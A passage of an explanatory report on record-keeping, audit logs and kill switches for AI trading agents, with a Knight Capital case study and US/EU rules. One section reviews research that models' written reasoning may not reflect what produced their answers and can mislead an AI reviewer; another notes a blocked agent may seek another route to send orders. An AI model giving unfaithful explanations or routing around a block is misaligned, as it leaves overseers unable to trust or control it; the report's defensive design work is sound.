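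The most serious obstacle is that providers withdraw their models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, after about 14 months. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. When an examiner asks about a two-year-old trade, the provider may be the only one who can still run the model. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, and Anthropic has committed to preserving its old models and hopes to offer them again, but a firm cannot count on either option.

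A firm that runs its own model on its own machines has more control. Shah found that a local model could be replayed exactly when it processed one request at a time with a fixed seed (a starting number for the random draws). In Khatchadourian's tests, two small local models repeated both their decisions and their tool calls in every usable case of a task with four fixed steps. But small local models may be worse at trading, and a firm shouldn't choose a worse one just because it is easier to replay.

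A firm can't count on being able to rerun a hosted model later, so it has to rely on the stored request and answer. These show an examiner exactly what the model received and returned, even if the provider has since changed or retired the model. The firm should also run any changed-input tests on important decisions while the model is still available. A retirement notice can set the deadline for testing open complaints and incidents.

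Some providers restrict these tests. For certain accounts and models, Anthropic rejects a request if the customer has edited anything that came before one of the model's earlier blocks of reasoning. The customer can remove those blocks and resend the request, but the model then answers without its earlier reasoning. The firm can avoid this problem by testing a decision that the system made in a single request, before any reasoning blocks existed.

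### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that this text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. It may therefore be an unreliable record of why Seller-07 sold, even though it looks ideal.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work, including experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a shortcut, in which the question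 affects the answer directly instead of through the written reasoning. That reasoning can contain everything needed to reach the answer even though the model didn't rely on it.

Hints are artificial, so ordinary use may differ, though *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that also found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings. But Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025), which the same review covers, found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation of how to divide an order among venues may therefore be more trustworthy than a sentence explaining why the price is likely to fall.

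Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied decisions more like a trader's, using agents that played poker in a simulator with a correct action for every hand. Wang checked separately whether the agent's decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that decision. The step from reasoning to decision was the weaker one. In about a third of the errors Wang could classify for the model Haiku, it stated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. When Haiku departed from its own rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

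A trading agent could likewise record a sensible rule about price and risk, then sell more cautiously than the rule implied. A reader who checked only whether the rule sounded sensible would miss the contradiction.

Sensible explanations can also leave out the main risk. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that a model favored pairs of stocks that move closely together and gave reasons based on the companies' names. A supervisor who read each reason alone might accept it, even though the two positions together were close to one large bet.

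Good explanations may even mislead the software that checks them. In one of Khatchadourian's banking tests, an AI checker had to decide whether to allow a customer's referral after the offer expired. It wrongly approved 18 of 20 requests when it could read the first model's reasoning and 1 of 20 when it couldn't. This was a single selected task, and removing the reasoning also made the input shorter, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. A firm that uses AI to review its agents should still try the review without the stated reasons.

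A firm using a hosted model usually doesn't have the model's full reasoning. Anthropic gives customers at most a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text that they can store but not read. OpenAI also shows users only a summary, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. The firm's readable record is therefore a summary of reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

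The firm should still keep the model's stated reasoning. The text proves that the model, or the provider's summarizer, produced those words at that time. Staff can check its factual claims against the stored documents, and a sentence such as "push the price down before the close" deserves an immediate investigation whether or not it caused the order. But the text doesn't prove what caused the order, so the log should label it "model's stated reason". An incident report should say "Seller-07 sold because of the supplier report" only if a changed-input test supports that claim. Otherwise, it should say that Seller-07 received the report, gave it as the reason and then sold.

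### How a hash chain reveals changes

A firm facing a complaint has a motive to edit its logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the usual software for tracing agents is designed for a cooperative operator. A hash chain offers some protection by using each entry's hash to calculate the next one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the first entry uses the fixed word GENESIS in place of a previous hash. The four-character hashes below are invented.

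| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:00:02, supplier report retrieved | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:00:09, plan to sell 30,000 shares in ten minutes | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 11:03:00, order sent to sell 1,500 shares | a94b | 03d8 |

Suppose someone later changes 30,000 to 3,000 in entry 2. The hash of the new text is 51f0, which doesn't match the stored a94b, so a simple program can find the change. If the editor replaces a94b with 51f0, entry 3 still lists a94b as the previous hash. Changing that to 51f0 also changes entry 3's own hash, say to c277.

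An editor with full access can recompute the hashes through to the end of the log, producing a new chain with no errors. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 remain a valid chain. To catch either change, the firm has to store the latest hash somewhere the editor can't reach, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends. If the firm had sent 03d8 to its outside auditor that evening, a chain ending in c277 or a94b wouldn't match the auditor's copy, which would expose the change. Anyone with full access can still rewrite whatever the firm has logged since it last sent a hash, so a busy desk might send one every hour. Some designs, including *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish these hashes on a blockchain, but an independent party that keeps dated copies would serve the same purpose. Hash chaining alone doesn't determine whether the log meets the SEC's storage format requirements.

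A hash chain can't show that an entry was false when it was logged. If a faulty feed supplied the wrong price, the chain will preserve it. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If an engineer lets Seller-07 call a news service through a connection that bypasses the logging software, the unlogged call will leave no gap in the sequence numbers and no broken hash.

Khatchadourian tested how easily missing events escape notice by having two small models reconcile accounts in 48 runs, then deleting either the first tool call or every tool call from the records. Repeated runs still appeared to agree perfectly, because all of them had lost the same calls. Checking for the tools each task required caught half of the damaged records. Comparing them with a second record, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught every one. But the same program produced both records, so a fault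 that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

A trading firm can also check its decision log against independent records. Every order in the gateway's log or the firm's CAT reports should trace back to a decision. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, which the firm can use to roughly check its count of model requests. If the firm estimates from the export that it made about 52,000 requests in a day, but its log contains 50,000, it should look for software that is calling the model without logging the requests.

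### Storage and sampling

These records need little storage. A system that makes 50,000 decisions a day and stores 20 kilobytes (roughly 3,000 words) for each produces 1 gigabyte a day. Over three years of 252 trading days each, the total is 756 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, not counting backups.

Long documents could increase this several times. At 100 kilobytes per decision, the same system would produce 5 gigabytes a day and almost 3.8 terabytes in three years. Much of that would be repetition, because every request contains the same standing instructions and many decisions use the same news report. As with system components, the firm can store each document once and put only its hash in the log. It can treat market data similarly if it keeps the archive and records exactly which update the system had received.

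A firm has little reason to save space by logging only a random sample of decisions. If it kept 1% of them, it would have a 99% chance of not having the one a customer disputes. For a system that needs only a standard record, the firm could keep everything for 90 days and then delete some records of routine decisions, while keeping those of large orders, changes of tactics, rejected orders and anything involved in a complaint. Before deleting any records, it would have to confirm that no rule requires keeping them.

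Sampling makes more sense for review, because no staff could read the whole log. Reading 50,000 decisions at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Reviewers can read every decision that triggered an alert and a random selection of the rest. If they check 300 random decisions and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that faults affect less than 1% of all decisions. For this system, that could still mean several hundred faulty decisions a day, so random review is a poor way to find rare problems.

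### Customer data and logs held by vendors

A complete log also contains customers' private information. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents with recordings of earlier runs, warns that recordings copy prompts and tool inputs and may contain secrets or personal data. The tool removes sensitive values before storing anything, but the log then differs from what the model received, which is a drawback for an accountability record.

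Guda and colleagues removed personal details before the model received them, replacing names with codes that only the company could translate. The log can then match the model's input exactly without containing names. Their model lost some useful context, and people had to handle the cases that needed it. Seller-07 would lose no useful context, because it can sell XYZ without knowing the fund's name. An agent that chooses investments for a retired couple needs their age and income, so its log will be sensitive, and the firm has to rely on encryption and on limiting who can read it.

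Privacy can also conflict with a hash chain, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining only the hash of each entry's private content and storing the content separately in encrypted form. The firm can then delete the content when the law allows and still verify the chain. The firm should add random characters to short items such as account numbers before hashing them, or someone could recover a number by hashing every possible one.

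A firm should copy everything it needs to reconstruct a decision into its own records on the day of the trade. If it leaves the logs with the vendor that runs the model or the strategy, it could lose access when the vendor changes or closes the service. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for a feature that stored customers' reusable prompts, and told customers to move the text into their own software. After the shutdown, a firm whose trading log identified a prompt only by its OpenAI reference would be unable to look up the text there. If a vendor refuses to provide a trading system's inputs and outputs, the firm can't reconstruct the system's decisions and probably shouldn't use it for anything important.

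### Reconstruction without the source code

Li wants firms to keep enough information to reconstruct material decisions "without requiring disclosure of source code or proprietary strategy logic." Li is largely right about source code. An examiner can follow the supplier report, the change of plan, the limit checks and the order without reading any code. A playback needs the code, but the firm can run it on its own computers while the examiner watches. The hashes in the system's register can show that this code is the version that traded that day.

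Strategy logic is much harder to withhold, because an agent's strategy may be written in its prompt, and the prompt is part of every model request. Suppose Seller-07 sold faster after bad news about a supplier. If its prompt included the instruction "sell faster after bad news about a supplier," the desk chose that response in advance. If the instruction was only "get the best price you can," the system came up with the response itself. An examiner needs to read the prompt to know which happened, and each case raises different questions for Helen Marsh, the system's owner.

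The firm could give the examiner everything except the prompt, and provide a hash of the prompt instead. If the examiner later asks for the text, they can use the hash to check that the firm hasn't changed it since. This limits how often the firm has to disclose a prompt, but doesn't help when the examiner needs to read it.

The rest of the log can reveal the strategy too. A competitor who obtained 50,000 decisions a day and the inputs to each could train a reasonably good imitation of Seller-07 without seeing its prompt or code. Changed-input tests reveal even more, since a table of how the system responds to 50 kinds of news is close to a description of its strategy. The firm should protect the log as carefully as the code and mark it as confidential when it gives a copy to a regulator.

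Li's condition is easier to meet for a smart order router with a learned venue ranker than for an agent. The router's inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, it has no prompt, and the firm can show which venue it chose and on what data without handing over the model. For an agent, the condition is realistic only if it means keeping the strategy from competitors and the public, because a regulator trying to explain an unusual order will often need to see some of the strategy.

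## Stopping and isolating a system

Staff may have only seconds to stop Seller-07's orders during an incident, though they can spend weeks studying its log afterward. They would usually start with a kill switch, which stops a system's new orders and, if the firm has set it up that way, cancels its resting ones. Isolation goes further by cutting the system off from order entry, data or credentials while the rest of the firm keeps trading.

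### A stop that doesn't depend on the system

An agent built on a language model receives an instruction to stop as more text, so the instruction is as unreliable as a limit in a prompt. The agent may also read it too late. Seller-07's model took six seconds to produce its eleven o'clock plan and couldn't have read a new message during that time, while the code around it could have kept sending orders from the earlier plan. An agent that has crashed can't read the message at all, and even a working agent may not pass it on to its sub-agents.

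The decision to stop also needs independent evidence. Li argues that a strategy agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own health or risk. An agent with a frozen price feed, for example, may report that everything is normal.

The stop should not depend on a vendor either. In a briefing it describes as nonbinding, ESMA (2026) expects firms to be able to suspend outsourced algorithmic trading without the provider's consent or help. A broker should likewise be able to block a customer-connected agent at its own gateway, even if the agent's provider doesn't respond.

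After the gateway blocks the orders, the firm should still tell the agent why. Otherwise the agent may treat the rejections as a technical fault and look for another way to send its orders.

### The four actions

Each of Li's four containment actions needs its own control, because a firm may want one without the others.

| Action | Where the control sits | Who may use it | What it leaves running | How it can fail |
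|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new orders | Order gateway | Owner, supervisor, deputies, monitoring staff and automatic triggers | The agent and its resting orders | Orders bypass the gateway |
| Cancel resting orders | Order gateway, with the exchange's switch as a backup | Supervisor or deputy, and automatic triggers in agreed cases | Existing positions and, without a pause, new orders | An order trades before the cancellation arrives |
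| Isolate the system | Credentials, tool permissions and network connections | Operations or security staff, on the supervisor's instruction | Other systems, including any that follow this one's instructions | A shared login or unexpired token still works |
| Preserve evidence | Log storage and the machines running the agent | Software at every pause, then staff outside the desk | Everything, because copying stops nothing | A restart erases the agent's memory |

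A pause should be easy to start and hard to lift. A mistaken pause usually causes only a delay, so anyone listed in the table should be able to start one alone. The gateway should apply the pause to the system code, so that the pause covers every version, and to any sub-agents. It should still accept cancellations and reductions in size, and discard the orders it refuses. If it stored them, lifting the pause would release a burst of orders based on old prices.

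Many of the trading firms that the FCA reviewed in 2025 ran their pre-trade controls on an internal server, so an order that breached a control couldn't leave the firm's gateway. Blocking all of a system's orders at the same point works well as a way to pause it. The FCA also found that some firms hadn't clearly defined who owned their controls, so the accountability record should name the person who maintains the pause switch as well as those who may use it.

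When Seller-07 is paused, a trader has to take over any unfinished sale. If it stops at 3:30 p.m. with 50,000 shares left, the fund still expects them to be sold by the close. The trader must first check which of the system's orders are still resting, to avoid selling the same shares twice.

#### Cancelling without making things worse

The firm should pause a system before cancelling its orders, or the system may replace them as fast as the gateway withdraws them. A cancellation is only a request until the venue confirms it, and some exchanges restrict cancellations of closing-auction orders in the last minutes of the day. The gateway should therefore list every order as cancelled, executed or unresolved.

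Cancelling all of a system's open orders can leave a position without its hedge. Suppose Buyer-02 has bought $3 million of shares and has resting orders to sell $3 million of an index fund, to protect the firm if the market falls. A mass cancellation removes the sell orders but leaves the shares. If the shares then fall 2%, the firm loses $60,000, much of which the hedge could have offset. The firm shouldn't rely on the system to label its own hedges, because a faulty system may mislabel them. The gateway can use the firm's position records to calculate whether an order would reduce the firm's exposure.

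A mass cancellation can also hurt the market, especially at night. Suppose buyers want 10,000 shares of a stock within five cents of the best price, and one system's orders account for 6,000 of them. If the firm cancels those orders, a customer selling 5,000 shares can sell only 4,000 within that range. Li warns that other automated systems may treat the missing orders as new information and withdraw their own, which would worsen the shortage.

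#### Isolation and evidence

Isolation takes longer to work than a pause if software checks a token's expiry time but not whether the firm has revoked it. A system that sends $1 million of orders a minute could send another $15 million using a token with 15 minutes left. The firm should therefore pause the system before isolating it. The gateway also needs its own credentials for cancelling orders, because the firm may otherwise be unable to cancel the system's open orders once it is disconnected.

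When staff isolate an agent that directs other agents, those agents may keep following its last instruction. The firm's register should list the systems that depend on each agent, so staff can decide whether to pause those too. Staff should also disable automatic restarts, since many computing services replace a stopped program within seconds.

The best time to save evidence is just after the pause, before anyone tries a repair. Software can copy the agent's memory, current settings, unfinished tasks and queued orders, then send the log's latest hash to the outside auditor. The copying shouldn't delay the pause. If the agent runs in a temporary environment that disappears when stopped, the firm should keep that environment running behind the closed gateway until the copy is complete.

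### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $450 million on August 1, 2012, because it kept a faulty system connected to the market while staff tried to repair it. The system was an order router that did not use AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled a customer's order, but didn't retest the function. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

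In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept the old code. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Between about 8:01 on the morning of August 1 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

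After the market opened, the eighth server handled 212 customer orders by sending millions of small ones. In 45 minutes, these resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or produce automatic alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

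Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when losses exceeded a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

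A pause at the gateway would have made the mistaken repair harmless, because the seven servers couldn't have sent any orders. Version codes could have helped earlier. The eighth server was running old code, which a register might still list as a known version, so a gateway should refuse retired versions as well as unregistered ones. ESMA's briefing also suggests checking that the small orders never add up to more than the original order. Power Peg's counter had once done this, but a check outside the router would have kept working after Knight moved the counter.

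#### How much Knight lost

Reported loss figures differ because they measure different things. On August 2, Knight Capital (2012) reported a pre-tax loss of about $440 million from closing the positions. The other figures in the table come from the third-quarter results it published later.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $440 million | The first figure for the trading loss |
| $457.6 million | The trading loss in the quarterly results |
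| $461.1 million | That loss plus $3.5 million in professional fees |
| $389.9 million | The whole company's net loss for the quarter, after tax benefits and including a $143 million write-down |
| $764.3 million | The quarterly loss attributable to common shareholders, including a $373.4 million noncash charge from the rescue financing |

The best figure for Knight Capital's trading loss is $457.6 million. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" is close to the total with fees. The trading loss alone was large enough that Knight's auditor expressed substantial doubt, in its report on the accounts, that the company could stay in business. Knight raised $400 million from investors within a week.

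Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013 for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss gave firms a much stronger financial reason to install a working stop than the fine did.

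### What each minute costs

A firm can estimate its exposure before a halt by multiplying the order rate, the average order value, and the time needed to detect the fault and stop the system. Suppose a faulty system sends 200 orders a minute at $5,000 each. If staff take three minutes to notice and two to stop it, it sends 1,000 orders worth $5 million.

| Arrangement | Time to detect | Time to stop | Orders sent | Exposure |
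|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person notices and acts | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Software sends an alert and a person acts | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 500 | $2.5 million |
| Software detects the fault and pauses the system | 30 seconds | Under 1 second | About 100 | About $500,000 |

The automatic pause prevents about $4.5 million of orders. An alert alone prevents $2.5 million, because the system keeps trading for the two minutes it takes a person to act.

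These figures assume that all the orders are in the same direction and that the system cancels none of them. They also include orders that haven't traded. If 60% of the $5 million has traded before the halt, the firm holds $3 million of unwanted positions and can still cancel the other $2 million.

A loss can be much smaller than the exposure behind it. Knight had $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, and its trading loss was about 7% of the total. At that rate, $5 million of exposure would lead to a loss of about $350,000. However, Knight's own trading moved prices heavily, so a small system in a busy stock might lose much less.

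An automatic trigger will sometimes stop a healthy system. The firm can limit the damage by using a sensitive trigger for pausing, which is easy to undo, and requiring stronger evidence before cancelling orders. If a pause trigger fires every day for no good reason, staff will get used to lifting the pause without investigating, so the firm should review false alarms as well as missed faults.

### Safe states short of a full stop

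Li suggests that firms have several restricted ways of operating, or safe states, so that mass cancellation isn't their only response. These states could include smaller orders, fewer messages, tighter price limits, fewer routes and a ban on taking new risk. For Buyer-02, the firm could approve the following states in advance.

| State | What Buyer-02 may do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Place orders of up to $250,000, with total exposure of up to $5 million | No open alerts |
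| Slowed | Place orders of up to $50,000, at a fifth of the usual message rate | Thin or unusually volatile trading |
| Restricted | Place limit orders at two venues, within a narrow price range | Prices that differ oddly between venues |
| Reduce only | Place orders that shrink its existing positions | An unanswered alert about exposure |
| Paused | Keep its resting orders | A suspected fault |
| Cancelled | Nothing, and the gateway withdraws its orders | A confirmed fault, or resting orders at bad prices |
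| Isolated | Nothing, and it loses access to data and tools | A suspected break-in, or orders that bypass the gateway |

Each state is a stricter version of the system's profile, which the gateway can load with one command. Software may move Buyer-02 to a stricter state, but only a person should move it back. Staff don't have to go through the states in order. Slowing a system makes sense when the market is doubtful but the system seems sound. If Knight had only slowed its router, though, the router would have made the same bad trades at a lower rate.

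The "reduce only" state depends on accurate position records. If the gateway's records show 10,000 shares when the firm holds only 2,000, Buyer-02 could sell 10,000 and leave the firm 8,000 short. When the records are in doubt, a pause is safer. "Reduce only" also has no obvious equivalent for Seller-07, which sells the fund's shares rather than managing the firm's risk. Its safe state is a pause, with a trader taking over the rest of the sale.

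### US guidance, the EU requirement and exchange switches

FINRA's main guidance on stopping algorithms is Regulatory Notice 15-09, *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015). It suggests practices in five areas: risk assessment and response, software development, testing, trading systems, and compliance. These include a quick way to disable an algorithm, alerts that quickly reveal unintended results, limits on outgoing messages, a procedure for recording significant system problems, and limits on traders' ability to override controls.

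The notice doesn't mention cancelling resting orders, which can still trade after a firm disables the algorithm that sent them, and it doesn't specifically suggest testing the stop. Even a firm that follows every practice in the notice may not have met its obligations. FINRA's topic page *Algorithmic Trading* still listed the notice's practices a decade later.

The Market Access Rule doesn't mention a kill switch either, but the Knight case shows that a firm can break the rule by being unprepared to stop its system. The SEC found, among other things, that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide employees through a serious technology incident. Following Notice 15-09 is optional, but a broker-dealer would therefore be unwise to go without a written stop procedure.

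Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues in an emergency. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel one system's orders without cancelling all of them.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures rather than connect a single button to every system, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen group of them. This is a useful test for a US firm, which would fail it if stopping Seller-07 at four venues took approval from four managers.

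Article 12 covers only cancellation. The rest of the regulation, which the Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) before it had a number, covers much of what else is needed to stop a system. Firms must have a policy on when to use the kill switch, be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. Compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who control the switch. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

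#### Switches at the exchange

An exchange's kill switch is most useful when the firm's own gateway has failed. US futures markets have used such tools for years. *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), from the CFTC, the federal futures regulator, lists kill switches among the safeguards that exchanges and other market participants had developed together. In slides for a CFTC committee, the futures industry association FIA explains that a firm's trading desk, its broker or the exchange can each run such controls. In Europe, ESMA's draft standard *RTS 7* (2015) called for both trading venues and their members to have kill functionality.

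Each exchange can cancel only the orders on its own market, so canceling Seller-07's orders on four venues would take four commands. An exchange may also recognize the firm's login but not the system using it, which is another reason to give Seller-07 its own login. Venues differ, so a broker-dealer that trades stocks should ask each one who may use its switch, which orders the switch cancels and whether it blocks new ones.

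With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange cancels a firm's resting orders when the connection drops, which helps a firm that can no longer send cancellations itself. FIA (2019) covers it separately from kill switches in its guide to automated trading systems. But a faulty system can trade all day over a good connection, as Knight's router would have done. A brief network failure can also remove orders the firm wanted to keep. The FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) lists cancel-on-disconnect alongside limits on order size and price, and a firm should likewise treat it as one control among several.

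### Handing over at night

At each change of shift, each supervisor may think the other is watching. Li proposes that the incoming team must actively accept responsibility, and that the handoff must list open incidents, unusual positions, disabled controls, recent system changes and important company news.

Suppose Anita Rao also supervises Buyer-02, which the firm allows to trade overnight. At 8 p.m. she hands it over to Luis Ortega with a note saying that engineers have switched off one price check until midnight and that a company in the portfolio will announce its results at 6 a.m. Rao remains responsible until Ortega accepts the note. If he hasn't accepted it by 8:05, the gateway moves Buyer-02 to "reduce only" and alerts them both. The record includes the note and the time Ortega accepted it, so an examiner can see who was responsible at 8:03.

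Alerts need a similar procedure. Knight's software sent 97 emails and took no further action when nobody responded. Li proposes that a system sending a serious alert should require an acknowledgment, contact someone else if none arrives, and enter a predetermined safe state if nobody has acknowledged the alert by a deadline.

The deadline should depend on how quickly the system can do harm. If the firm will accept at most $500,000 of unwanted orders and the system can send $1 million a minute, the whole response can take only 30 seconds. That is too short for someone who may be asleep or away from the desk, so the gateway should pause the system first and then call the supervisor. A system that can send only $20,000 a minute would take 25 minutes to reach that limit, so the firm could give Ortega five minutes to respond and his deputy another five before the gateway acts.

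Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. Ortega might tap "accept" on his phone and go back to sleep, so the firm should set a second deadline for deciding whether to stop the system or let it continue. He also needs the authority and equipment to stop it from wherever he is. EU rules require real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. They also require firms to test their out-of-hours contact procedures periodically, so that staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

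### Testing the stop

Examiners may want to know when a firm would use its kill switch and how the firm tests it. Securities Lawyer 101 reproduces a list of questions for firms that covers both. A firm can answer them much more convincingly with drill results than with a policy.

A sensible schedule for Seller-07 would be an automatic test of the pause before each market open, a full drill every quarter and a yearly exercise that includes the venues. At least one drill a year should be unannounced and at night, because staff who expect a drill will be ready for it. A simple system with a light record may need only the automatic test and one drill a year. The firm should also run a drill after changing the stop. ESMA's briefing includes changes to kill-switch logic among those that should lead a firm to consider retesting.

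A firm should run most of a drill on a copy of its system, so that a test fault can't send real orders. Because this doesn't show that the live switch works, the firm should also pause the live system at a quiet time and confirm that the gateway rejects a harmless test order. EU firms have to stress-test their trading systems and controls every year, including the kill functionality, with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. The extra volume matters because a faulty system may flood the gateway that has to stop it.

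The scenarios below use Seller-07 and Buyer-02. The time limits are examples, and each firm should set its own based on how much exposure it can accept.

| Scenario | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Seller-07 sends duplicate orders at 200 a minute | The gateway pauses it within 35 seconds, and no later order leaves |
| The agent freezes and ignores every message | The pause works without a reply from the agent |
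| One venue doesn't confirm cancellations | Within two minutes of the command, staff know the status of every order |
| Buyer-02 keeps changing tactics as it nears its exposure limit | The gateway enforces the limit, and the supervisor decides whether to pause it |
| An alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the supervisor doesn't answer | The deputy answers, or the safe state begins on time |
| An engineer proposes restoring an old version during the incident | The system stays paused until staff have saved the evidence and tested the old version |

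The fourth scenario comes from Li, who also suggests testing correlated selling by several systems, conflicting prices between venues and the loss of an important outside service. The drill should establish whether the right person received the alert, understood it and had the authority to act. The last scenario repeats Knight's mistake and tests whether staff will leave a system switched off when they believe they have a quick fix.

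A drill record needs times, not just a pass or fail. The record of the first scenario might look like this.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The copy of Seller-07 begins sending duplicates |
| 14:00:30 | The gateway detects them, pauses the system and alerts Anita Rao |
| 14:00:31 | Software starts copying the evidence |
| 14:01:10 | Rao acknowledges the alert |
| 14:01:40 | Rao orders the cancellation of 60 resting orders |
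| 14:01:43 | The test venues confirm 58 cancellations |
| 14:04:20 | Staff establish that the other two orders had already traded |
| 14:05:00 | The evidence copy is complete |

The pause passed easily, but the cancellation failed because it took two minutes and 40 seconds to find out what had happened to the last two orders. The firm should record the failure, name someone to fix it and repeat that part of the drill. If it recorded only that Seller-07 had stopped in 30 seconds, the same delay could cause trouble in a real incident.

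### Approving a restart

Restarting needs more care than stopping, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm. Both Seller-07's owner, Helen Marsh, and its supervisor, Rao, should have to approve a restart. No agent should be able to restart itself or another agent.

Before they sign, staff should save the evidence, check every order and position against the venues' records, empty any queue of old orders, and confirm which version will start on each server. A repair that changes the system's behavior is a material change, so it needs the usual tests and approval even if a client is waiting.

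Sometimes nobody will find the cause, because a language model may not repeat its mistake when staff run it again. The firm can still restart the system if an outside control would catch the same behavior next time. For example, if Seller-07 sold too fast and nobody could identify why, the gateway could cap its selling speed. Without such a control, the system should stay off. For the first hour after a restart, the system should run in the "slowed" state while someone watches it. Whoever approves the restart should record in the approval who may return the system to normal and what that person needs to see first.

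## Keeping the record and producing it to an examiner

An examiner can review drill results, restart approvals and decision logs only if the firm still has them. SEC Rule 17a-4 sets the minimum periods for keeping a broker-dealer's required records. The rule covers most of an accountability record, but it is unclear whether it covers the part that explains why a system sent an order.

### How long to keep each part

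The table applies the July 2026 text of the rule, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, to the documents a firm would have for its systems. If the minimum retention period is a fixed three or six years, the firm must keep the record easily accessible for the first two years.

| Part of the record | Category in the rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
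| Order memoranda | Records of orders and of the firm's own trades | Three years |
| Daily list of purchases and sales | Blotters | Six years |
| Emails, chats and handoff notes about a system | Business communications | Three years |
| A customer's grant of discretion | Evidence of discretionary authority | Three years |
| Contracts with model and agent providers | Written agreements | Three years |
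| Terms on which a customer connects an agent | Probably account terms | Six years after the account closes |
| Supervisory procedures, including the stop procedure | Compliance and supervisory manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Capability and constraint profile | Probably risk-control documents | Three years after the firm stops using the controls |
| Register of systems and version manifests | None | None |

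These periods start at different times. Suppose Buyer-02, the system that trades the firm's own money, bought shares on October 15, 2026, under a profile dated October 1. The firm could discard the memorandum of that trade in October 2029. If it replaced the profile in March 2028, it would have to keep the old one until March 2031. The rule doesn't give a starting date for the three years for contracts and grants of authority, so a cautious firm would count from the day the contract or grant ends.

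The firm must keep every revision of its procedures manual. Under the rule, the manual covers compliance with the law and the supervision of each "natural person" at the firm. Seller-07 is software, not a natural person, but the procedures for controlling its orders are part of complying with the law, so they belong in the manual.

Rule 17a-3 requires firms above certain size thresholds to document how they manage credit, market and liquidity risk. The Market Access Rule requires a written description of the controls on orders, and the firm must keep that description for as long as it would keep a procedures manual. If a profile contains the description, the firm must keep the profile for the same period.

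Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention a register of systems. FINRA Rule 4511 sets a default retention period of six years for records that FINRA requires without specifying a period, but FINRA doesn't require a register either. The firm should keep each register entry for as long as it keeps any record that contains the system's code.

The rule allows for changing software in one case. A firm must keep reports on unusual activity in customer accounts, or be able to reproduce them, for 18 months. If a system change makes a report impossible to reproduce, the firm must give the examiner the parameters it used at the time. A similar provision would work well for trading agents, but this one applies only to those reports.

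### Whether prompts and model output are records

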